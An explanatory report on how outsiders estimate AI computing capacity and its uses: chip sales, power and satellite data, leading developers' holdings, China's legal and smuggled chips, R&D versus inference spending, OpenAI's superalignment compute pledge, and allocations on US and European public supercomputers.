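Pilz and colleagues compared the list with figures for chip production and estimated that it covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025. It covers famous machines best, including about half of the computers used for the 25 largest known training runs. It includes few computers that use Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, because Google rarely announces where it installs them.

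This list is too incomplete to give a world total, but it can give fair estimates of each country's share if the missing machines resemble the known ones. There is some evidence that they do. On the list, about 75% of capacity is in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI's *AI chips* separately estimates, from customs records and domestic production, that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

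The agreement on the American share is reassuring because the two methods have little in common. China's share is harder to estimate. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's site data as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China reveals little about its computers. But a list that undercounts China's machines can still overstate China's share if it undercounts American machines by more. That may be why the list gives China a larger share than the customs records do.

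### Chip sales

The widest count, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, starts with the companies that sell the chips. It covers the main designers, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and converts their chips into H100e. It compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, which for an H100 is about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. The ratios between chips' speeds are usually much the same at 16 bits, because halving the length of the numbers normally doubles a chip's speed.

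Few of these companies say how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI mostly estimates sales by dividing revenue by price. Nvidia's estimates can be checked against figures from its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had sold four million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and three million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell figure is about 15% too low, perhaps because Epoch AI overestimated the price. Each Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H100e, so the missing chips amount to more than a million H100e.

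Other estimates are harder to check. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and works out a price from the cost of the parts. Epoch AI is least confident in its Amazon figures. Most of its 90% intervals run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. It does not track some smaller makers, which probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute.

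Sales figures don't show who ends up with the chips, because many go first to companies that build servers. To estimate ownership, Epoch AI combines Nvidia's statements about its largest customers with analysts' estimates and the customers' own spending. For example, analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data centre sales in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's total investment than the year before. This was implausible during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

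### Converting power to chips

OpenAI is the only leading AI developer to have disclosed its total computing capacity over several years, and it did so in gigawatts of electrical power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures to chips. An H100 in a standard server accounts for 1,275 watts, including its share of the server's other parts. Network equipment and other computing hardware add about 14%, which brings the total to roughly 1,450 watts. The same sum for an older and a newer chip shows how much efficiency has improved:

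| Chip | Power per chip, with servers and network | Capacity | Power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 930 W | 0.32 H100e | 2,900 W |
| H100 (2022) | 1,450 W | 1 H100e | 1,450 W |
| GB200 (2024) | 2,090 W | 2.53 H100e | 830 W |

Disclosures by CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, support the H100 figure. In 2024, its chip count rose by 197,000 and its power capacity by 290 megawatts. Nearly all the new chips were probably H100s or the similar H200s. Epoch AI calculated that the increase came to 1,472 watts per chip, within about 1% of the figure from the server specifications.

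To convert OpenAI's power, Epoch AI also needs to know which chips it was using. It assumes that each year's additions matched the mix that Nvidia was selling about three months earlier. OpenAI added 1.3 gigawatts in 2025. If all of it had gone to H100s, that would have been about 890,000 H100e, and if all of it had gone to GB200s, about 1.57 million. Epoch AI's estimate falls between the two, at about 1.36 million. The totals at the end of each year are as follows:

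| End of year | Disclosed power | Estimated capacity | Power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | 1,940 W |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | 1,550 W |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 H100e | 1,090 W |

OpenAI's electrical power grew 9.5-fold in two years while its computing capacity grew about 17-fold, so tracking only its electricity would have missed almost half of the growth in computing capacity.

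The largest uncertainty is whether OpenAI's power figures cover only computing equipment or also cooling and lighting. Epoch AI thinks it 90% likely that they cover only computing equipment. If they cover everything, the 2025 estimate would fall to just over a million H100e. Rounding matters more for the early figures, since an error of 0.05 gigawatts is a quarter of the 2023 total but less than 3% of the 2025 total. With these and other uncertainties included, the 90% interval for 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e.

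OpenAI's spending provides a check on the estimate from power. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or about $1.86 million an hour. At $1.50 to $2 per H100e-hour, that would pay for an average of 0.9 to 1.2 million H100e over the year, which is about right for a company that began the year with under 0.4 million and ended it with 1.7 million. Epoch AI's more careful version of this calculation gives 1.64 million for the end of 2025, very close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for 2024, when OpenAI spent $6.8 billion. The estimate for the end of that year is 506,000 H100e from spending and about 385,000 from power. The intervals overlap, so either method could be wrong.

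The two kinds of evidence agree less well for Anthropic. In a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. But Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing that year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for it, since it uses many Amazon and Google chips. The memo may also be wrong, because OpenAI was estimating a competitor's capacity. Epoch AI therefore gives a wide interval for Anthropic.

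Researchers can also convert chip counts into power demand. Epoch AI estimates that powering every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Epoch multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networks and cooling. The estimate assumes that all the chips are installed and running at full power, so actual demand was lower.

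### Satellite images and permits

Analysts can also look for the buildings. AI data centres resemble warehouses from above, but they have large cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling units are the most informative, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch AI counts and measures the fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to estimate the data centre's power use and then its number of chips.

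At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The flow of cooling water listed in a permit implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts. But the same method gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken another kind of cooling unit for cooling towers.

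That error was large enough to notice, but smaller ones can be found only by checking an estimate against other evidence. Epoch AI had six sources for the power capacity of a site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle provides computers for OpenAI. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. It thinks about 80% of its power estimates for individual sites are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

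Before construction starts, local permits often show how many buildings and generators a company plans. But plans change, some of the largest sites have too few generators to supply their full power, and many local governments don't put permits online. Amazon's standard data centres are harder to spot in satellite images because they have no obvious fans outside, and searches miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Neither permits nor images can reliably show whose programs are running inside.

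Even so, this work now covers far more than the earlier list of supercomputers. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database included 46% of the world's installed AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. In one count of the known sites, Epoch AI ranks Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, first by power, at 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis uses 946 megawatts but has the most computing capacity, about 1.1 million H100e, because its chips do more work per watt.

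### From chips sold to chips in use

These methods count different things, which people often confuse. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if chips take three months to install, and about 12 million if they take six. The rest were in transit, in storage or waiting for a building or power.

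The owner of a chip is often not its user. For example, SpaceX owns the first Colossus data centre, but since May 2026 Anthropic has rented all of it and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A count by owner would list this capacity under SpaceX, and a count by user would list it under Anthropic. Listing it under both would count it twice.

A rented chip may also be idle. Epoch AI counts compute as used by a developer if it is available to that developer, even if some of the chips are idle. According to interface, a European think tank, utilisation in clusters shared by several customers is often only 30–40%. A developer with a million H100e could therefore be doing less computing than a competitor with 700,000.

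Some compute is hard to assign to a single company. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total, though including them could raise it by up to about 25%. Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud companies use to serve its models, so Epoch AI includes them in Anthropic's total. The comparison between the two companies therefore slightly favours Anthropic.

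### What the leading developers had

Epoch AI published estimates for five developers in September 2026:

| Developer | Available compute, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

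OpenAI and Google DeepMind are too close to rank. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval, because most of its chips are at two well-documented sites and SpaceX has had to disclose a good deal to investors. The intervals for DeepMind and Meta are wide mainly because their parent companies also use AI chips for other purposes, such as choosing advertisements.

The five central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. The five would probably have had less than half even if only 12 million were running. 6.1 million is 51% of 12 million, but slower installation would also have left Google and Meta with fewer working chips, which would reduce the 6.1 million. The rest went to smaller AI companies, cloud customers, and uses such as recommendation systems, image generation and biology.

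World totals are therefore a poor guide to what the leading developers can do. Someone who assumed that these developers had all the world's AI compute would overestimate their capacity by a factor of two or three. Because they hold only part of the total, they can also grow faster than the world supply for a while by taking a larger share. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples. Their share would reach about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow little faster than chip production.

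### Whether the growth can continue

The capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Growth of 2.5-fold is still extremely fast. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e were less than a year old at the end of the year. If 2026 sales are 2.5 times as high, they will add about 33 million, more than all previous years combined. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom alone shipped TPUs worth two million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the same quarter, more than in all of 2025. The record for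 the largest single site has grown even faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

An earlier entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the main limits on chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. The processors themselves were not the bottleneck. Electricity may become a bigger problem. Pilz and colleagues calculated that if the trends to early 2025 continued, the leading machine in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They expected power to be the main constraint, although developers might avoid it by splitting a training run across several sites.

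Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI has estimated that a company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, buy tens of thousands in about six months and build a data centre in one to two years, while a new chip factory takes four to five years. On this estimate, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

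The largest developers show little sign of this slowdown so far. The estimate used a recent growth rate of 2.2-fold a year for OpenAI's compute, but OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Part of the increase may be due to higher prices, since the cost of renting chips rose about 30% in early 2026. Lead times can also be shorter than usual, as when xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days.

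Money is probably the firmest limit over several years. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, and worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so increasing capacity 2.5-fold in a year requires nearly doubling spending. After three more years of such growth, spending would reach about $7 trillion a year.

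Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment by five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings. It also cites a case study of Anthropic that found financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. These findings are compatible, because the current rate of growth could well last another year or two but is unlikely to last until 2030 unless AI brings in far more revenue than it does now. Even if spending stopped rising, the stock of compute would grow for years.

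### How much compute China has

China's total is harder to estimate because its chips come from both legal and illegal sources. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers have officially bought about 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips since 2022. These are mostly weaker versions that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is much less certain, ranging from 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e for 2024 and 2025, so China may have smuggled more Nvidia compute than it bought legally.

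Smugglers don't publish accounts, so the estimate relies on court cases, news reports and missing stock. In one case, American prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of sending at least $500 million worth of Nvidia servers to China. Epoch AI notes that two other research groups, CNAS and ChinaTalk, estimated somewhat lower figures, though all the ranges overlap.

Among Chinese chip makers, Huawei is by far the largest. Epoch AI estimates that its chips added 180,000 H100e in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. Cambricon, a smaller company, sold about 135,000 of its main AI chip over the same two years. Each has roughly a quarter of the computing power of an H100, so together they add about 35,000 H100e.

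| Source of chips | Estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Official Nvidia sales since 2022 | 400,000 | |
| Huawei, 2024 | 180,000 | 130,000–240,000 |
| Huawei, 2025 | 530,000 | 450,000–620,000 |
| Cambricon, 2024–2025 | 35,000 | |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips, 2024–2025 | | 300,000–1,600,000 |

The central estimates are about 1.1 million H100e without smuggling and 1.4 to 2.7 million with it, or 7% to 14% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. The customs-based estimate of about 10% is within this range. All of China therefore had perhaps as much AI compute as one or two of the leading American developers. But Chinese companies can use more than this, because they may legally rent advanced chips abroad, and those chips don't count toward China's stock.

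Satellite images are beginning to provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of power. This is 2,100 watts per H100e, compared with about 850 at Colossus 2. Anyone who estimated China's compute from its electricity use would get a figure about 2.5 times too high if they assumed that its data centres were as efficient as the newest American ones.

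Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia soon. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that Nvidia will produce roughly 200 times as much computing capacity as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028.

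Imports could change China's position much faster. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues against looser export controls on the grounds that three million H200 chips would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so a shipment of that size would at least double China's stock. Nvidia had American licences to sell H200s in China by early 2026 but had not shipped any by the end of January. Over the next few years, China's total probably depends more on American export policy and its enforcement than on Chinese factories.

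## Finding out what companies use their compute for

A company's total compute limits how much research it can do, but many of its chips are used to answer customers' requests (inference). Few companies publish how they divide their compute between final training runs, experiments and inference, so outsiders usually estimate the split from spending. They start with what the company paid for research and development (R&D) compute and for inference. Then they estimate what its released models cost to train and subtract that from the R&D figure. The remainder covers experiments, generating training data and training models that the company never released.

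### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Epoch AI used this method to estimate what OpenAI did with its compute in 2024. Because OpenAI rented nearly all its chips, its payments to cloud companies covered almost everything it used. The New York Times and The Information, a technology news site, had reported on documents that OpenAI showed to investors. According to their reports, the year's compute costs were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research.

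OpenAI had amortized the research cost, which means that its accounts spread the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so that $1 billion in the accounts stood for $2 billion of actual spending:

$3 billion + $2 billion + $1.8 billion = $6.8 billion

That makes about $7 billion in total, $5 billion for R&D and about $2 billion for inference. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years instead, R&D would come to $6 billion. But the $1 billion may also have included part of the cost of 2023 research, in which case OpenAI spent less than this in 2024. Epoch AI added training and research together because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them.

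The next step was to estimate the cost of the final training runs. Models come out some months after a company pays to train them, so Epoch AI looked at those that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. Epoch AI thought that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The number of chips came partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. Values near the middle of each range give

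63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 per chip-hour ≈ $390 million

The three lowest values together give $130 million, and the three highest give $1.2 billion. Epoch AI later used a round figure of $200 million when it compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-5, so one research group's numbers for one model can differ by a factor of two.

For the other models, Epoch AI had better evidence about the number of operations than about the chips, so it converted operations into money:

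cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Training GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If it took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, on chips that reached 30% of their peak speed (30% utilisation) and cost $2 an hour each, training would have cost about $37 million, a tenth as much as for GPT-4.5.

The final runs together cost roughly $500 million, or about 10% of spending on R&D compute. The exact percentage isn't very reliable, but the conclusion that final runs were a small part of the total is reliable. Even if GPT-4.5's final run had cost $1.2 billion, it would have been less than a quarter of the $5 billion spent on R&D compute.

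The totals are less certain, because the documents dated from September 2024 and included a forecast for the last three months of the year. But the totals fit what else was known about OpenAI. The company had revenue of about $3.7 billion and was losing a lot of money, so it must have spent well over $4 billion. Inference costs of $1.8 billion would have left a plausible margin of about 50% on serving customers.

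### The shift towards inference in 2025

By a similar calculation, OpenAI split its compute spending roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for R&D compute that year. Subtracting that from the $16.3 billion of cloud spending in Epoch AI's documentation leaves about $7.3 billion for inference. The R&D share therefore fell from 74% to about 55%, although the 2025 figure combines a projection with a later report and could easily be off by several percentage points.

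Total spending grew 2.4-fold, but R&D spending grew only 1.8-fold while inference spending roughly quadrupled.

Anthropic had a similar split. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, so R&D was 60% of the total. These figures also come from company projections, but The Information saw them in December, when little of the year was left to project.

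### MiniMax and Z.ai

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. Most of their models are also public, which makes the final runs easier to estimate. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Both companies spent far less than OpenAI and work in a different country, so the similar pattern at OpenAI in 2024 was probably not peculiar to that company or year.

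Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* gives inference figures for the two companies. Its R&D figure for Z.ai is lower, probably because it covers a different period.

| Company | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share | Final runs as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $9 billion | $7.3 billion | 55% | No estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | No estimate |
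| MiniMax, 2024–25 | $141 million | $40 million | 78% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | $180–216 million | $10 million | 95% | 12.3% |

Z.ai's models could be widely used even though its inference bill is tiny, because other organisations can download many of them and run them on their own computers. OpenAI's figures also leave out some use of its models, since they exclude the chips that Microsoft uses to run them in its own products.

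The evidence is mixed on whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked for the leaders. MiniMax's high share for final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two.

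All these percentages are shares of spending, and the shares of operations would differ. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, because jobs fail, researchers stop to fix bugs, and chips wait between runs. If OpenAI's final runs used chips twice as efficiently as its experiments, they took 9.6% of the spending but about 18% of the operations. The spending figure may be more useful for judging whether research is short of compute, since a chip idle between experiments is still unavailable for anything else.

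### Why Google and Meta are harder

OpenAI and Anthropic do little besides develop and sell AI models, so nearly all their compute belongs in one of the three categories. Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend videos and posts. Google uses them in search as well, and rents them to other companies, including Anthropic. Anyone estimating how Google DeepMind divides its compute must first work out how much of Google's compute it has.

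Google has disclosed that about half its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. It would be a mistake to subtract that half and give DeepMind the rest. Google Cloud also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, while some of the other half goes to advertising and search. As a share of Google's total,

DeepMind's compute = 50% − other internal uses + Gemini in Google Cloud

Epoch AI guesses that other internal uses are larger than Gemini's use in the cloud business, which would put DeepMind below half. If other internal uses take 20% of the total and Gemini's use in the cloud business takes 10%, DeepMind has 40%, or about 1.6 million of the 4 million H100e that Google probably had running at the end of 2025. Swapping the two percentages gives DeepMind 60%, or 2.4 million. Google hasn't published either percentage, and both results for DeepMind fall within Epoch AI's range.

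Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100 chips, some not yet installed. Outside analysts thought it split its compute about evenly between advanced AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025. Later that year, Meta reorganised its AI work, promised its new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute", and began renting chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The laboratory's share has probably risen since, but nobody outside Meta knows by how much.

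Uncertainty about these shares is the main reason Epoch AI's ranges are wider for DeepMind and Meta than for OpenAI. The top of the range is 2.5 times the bottom for DeepMind, 2.7 times for Meta and 1.75 times for OpenAI. These ranges cover only each laboratory's total compute. Splitting DeepMind's total between research and inference would require another guess, and the result would be too uncertain to compare with OpenAI's split.

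Even with Google's internal records, how to divide its computing between general AI research and other uses would be partly a matter of opinion. Meta's recommendation systems are large transformers, much like language models, and DeepMind's research may help Google sell advertisements. When an experiment serves both purposes, somebody at each company has to decide which budget pays for it.

### Which evidence to trust

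Filings for share sales are the strongest evidence, because a company that misleads investors in one can face lawsuits and penalties. But an honest filing may still omit the figure a researcher wants. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public, established its total costs far better than earlier press reports had. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter and had revenue of $11.6 billion.

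The $5.6 billion includes research as well as serving customers, so the ratio between those numbers doesn't give the profit on serving customers. Suppose that compute is the only cost of serving customers. If Anthropic keeps 80% of its revenue after paying that cost, inference takes $2.3 billion and leaves $3.3 billion for R&D. If it keeps 60%, inference takes $4.6 billion and leaves $1 billion. The same two totals therefore fit an R&D share of 59% or of 17%.

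Changes in the ratio are also hard to interpret. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, the ratio of revenue to compute spending fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third. A shift towards research could cause such a fall, but Anthropic attributed it mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute that cost more than usual.

Sworn testimony is the next best source, because lying under oath is a crime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. This is good evidence of what OpenAI planned, but plans change, and he gave a total without breaking it down by use.

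Ordinary company statements deserve less trust, because the company chooses what to count and rarely explains how. They are more convincing when other evidence supports them. For example, OpenAI's cloud bills are consistent with its figures for electrical power. Google's statement that half its compute goes to its cloud business has no such support, and an estimate of DeepMind's compute depends heavily on that figure.

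Leaks vary the most in reliability. A leaked bill or set of audited accounts can be better evidence than a public statement, while a leaked pitch to investors may contain optimistic forecasts. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* cites a source with direct knowledge of Amazon's billing, who put Anthropic's 2024 payments at $1.35 billion. That is a little over half of the $2.5 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on all its cloud computing that year, so the figures are compatible. But a cloud bill doesn't show what the customer used the chips for.

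Analysts' guesses are the weakest evidence, and they can be hard to recognise once other people repeat them. Epoch AI labelled its two-year amortization period as an assumption, but someone who quotes the $5 billion figure may leave that out. Repeated figures can also be mistaken for independent confirmation. Voronoi gives the same figures for Anthropic as Epoch AI does, but this adds little evidence if both rely on the same press reports.

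By these standards, MiniMax and Z.ai, the smallest developers in the table, have the best-documented R&D spending. The evidence for OpenAI and Anthropic shows that R&D took at least about half their compute in 2025. There isn't enough evidence to show even that for DeepMind and Meta.

The companies probably know in detail what they use their compute for. Forlini describes software that Anthropic built to assign its work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at different cloud companies. A company can't do this well without knowing what each job is for. The software also makes it harder for outsiders to guess a chip's use from its type, because Anthropic can move work from one type to another.

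### When one use looks like another

Even a company with perfect records would have to decide what counts as inference. Developers train many models on text that other models have written. Generating this text is inference, but its purpose is training, and Denain and Wu count it as R&D. Reinforcement learning raises the same problem within a training run, because the model generates attempted answers for much of the run. The problem also arises when companies run AI agents to write code for their own researchers.

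Suppose a company uses its compute as follows:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Answering customers | 40% |
| Writing training data | 15% |
| Running AI agents for its researchers | 10% |
| Experiments and training runs | 35% |

A company could truthfully report that 60% of its compute goes to R&D and that 65% goes to inference, because some inference is done for R&D. This overlap will matter more if AI does a growing share of research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* avoids some of the confusion by giving synthetic training data its own category. It projects that the leading company will use 20% of its compute for synthetic data and 35% for experiments.

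The split between experiments and final runs depends on whether the model was released. If OpenAI spent $300 million on a full-scale run and never released the result, that money would be counted as spending on experiments. The 90% of R&D compute not counted as final runs in 2024 may therefore include a few very large training runs as well as thousands of small tests.

Separating research on AGI from research on products is harder still. A method that makes a model cheaper to run increases profits, but it also lets the company run more automated researchers on the same chips. Training a video generator counts as R&D too, though it may contribute little to general intelligence. MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo, brought in about a third of the company's revenue in 2025, so MiniMax has good reason to train it whether or not it brings AGI closer. R&D compute is therefore better treated as an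 upper limit on the compute a company devotes directly to AGI.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% for alignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on superalignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend when the systems are much smarter than people. Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised to use 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" for this work over four years.

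Outsiders could never have checked this promise, partly because nobody knew what it was 20% of. If "secured" meant the chips OpenAI was using, the team would have received at most roughly 21,000 H100e, based on Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023. That would have been only 1.2% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, when 20% would have been about 350,000 H100e. If "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received, the promise was larger. It was also unclear whether the team would get the full 20% every year or receive it in parts over the four years.

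Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do on safety and was committed to doing it. That July, five US senators asked whether OpenAI would keep its promise. The company answered that it had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years, and that the commitment had always covered safety work throughout the company, not just one team's.

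The original announcement partly supports this answer, because it said OpenAI expected other teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the compute for work on a particular long-term problem. "Safety work throughout the company" could also include testing a product before release or stopping a chatbot from giving harmful answers, which OpenAI would need to do anyway. Leike's account of the shortage is credible, since he led the team and would have known when it couldn't get chips. OpenAI could have given his team too little compute and still reached 20% under its broader definition.

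OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the figures that would settle this, and no other leading developer seems to regularly report its safety compute. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai put all R&D in a single category, so outsiders can't tell whether safety research received 1% or 30% of Anthropic's $4.1 billion of R&D compute in 2025. A published percentage would also need a definition of safety compute, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

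## Finding out what national supercomputers are used for

Governments publish far more about their supercomputers than companies do about their data centres. Most public machines are shared, so researchers have to apply for time on them, and the agencies in charge usually announce who got it and why. These announcements show fairly well what the open machines are used for. Governments also run secret machines, and outsiders studying those have to rely on budgets, contracts and power supplies.

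### How researchers get time on a public machine

The best-documented scheme is INCITE, a US Department of Energy programme. It grants time on Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and on Aurora and the smaller Polaris, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Anyone in the world can apply. Panels of scientists judge the proposals, and staff at each laboratory check that the software is ready for the machine. Successful projects are given time in node-hours. A node is one of the many linked computers that make up a supercomputer, and a node-hour is the use of one node for an hour. For 2026, the programme received 143 proposals asking for more than 141 million node-hours and awarded time to 75 projects (INCITE, 2025).

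An INCITE list covers only part of what a machine does, because the programme controls about 60% of the available time. A second Department of Energy programme gets 10% to 30%, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025), and the laboratories award most of the rest themselves. The hours awarded also differ from the hours used. Twice a year, the second programme takes back some unused hours and gives them to other projects.

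The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), serves American AI researchers who can't get access to industry's computers. Its pilot combines computers, data and models from government agencies with contributions from outside government (Gil and Jha, 2024, *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources*).

EuroHPC, a joint programme of the EU and more than 30 countries, typically controls up to half the time on the machines it helps to pay for, and the host countries award the rest. Its list of projects can therefore miss half of a machine's work. EuroHPC also runs separate competitions for AI. The projects that win time through them are easy to count, but that count leaves out any projects that use AI but won time through the general competitions. Nearly every project on the UK's AI Research Resource involves AI, so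 it is more useful to sort those projects by the kind of AI work they do.

### Counting the AI projects on Frontier and Aurora

INCITE (2026) publishes a short sheet on each project, with its field, its node-hours and a summary of the research. The announcement gives the number of projects as 75, but the file lists 78. The following count covers 75 of them, which received 69.4 million node-hours, and applies three rules for what makes something an AI project:

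| Rule | Projects | Share of node-hours | Share adjusted for 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or running AI models appears to be most of the work | 9 | 12% | 15% |
| Machine learning is part of the method | 24 | 31% | 38% |
| The summary mentions AI at all | 30 | 38% | 45% |

The last column matters because the amount of computing in a node-hour depends on the machine. At peak, an Aurora node can do about 5 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, more than three times as many as a Frontier node. AI projects also have a larger share of the hours on Aurora, at 45% under the middle rule, compared with 21% on Frontier.

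Other reasonable rules give different answers. Only two of the 75 projects have computer science as their field, and one of those studies quantum computing, so a search for AI under that heading would find one project, with 4% of the hours. Counting every project whose main product is an AI model would add at least two to the nine in the first row, bringing their share to 15%.

One of those two, led by Randy Churchill of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, shows why the rule makes such a difference. Churchill's team wants an AI model that can quickly predict turbulence in a fusion reactor. To get the training data, the team plans to run more than a million conventional physics simulations. These aren't AI, but they account for much of the project's computing and may well take most of its 600,000 node-hours.

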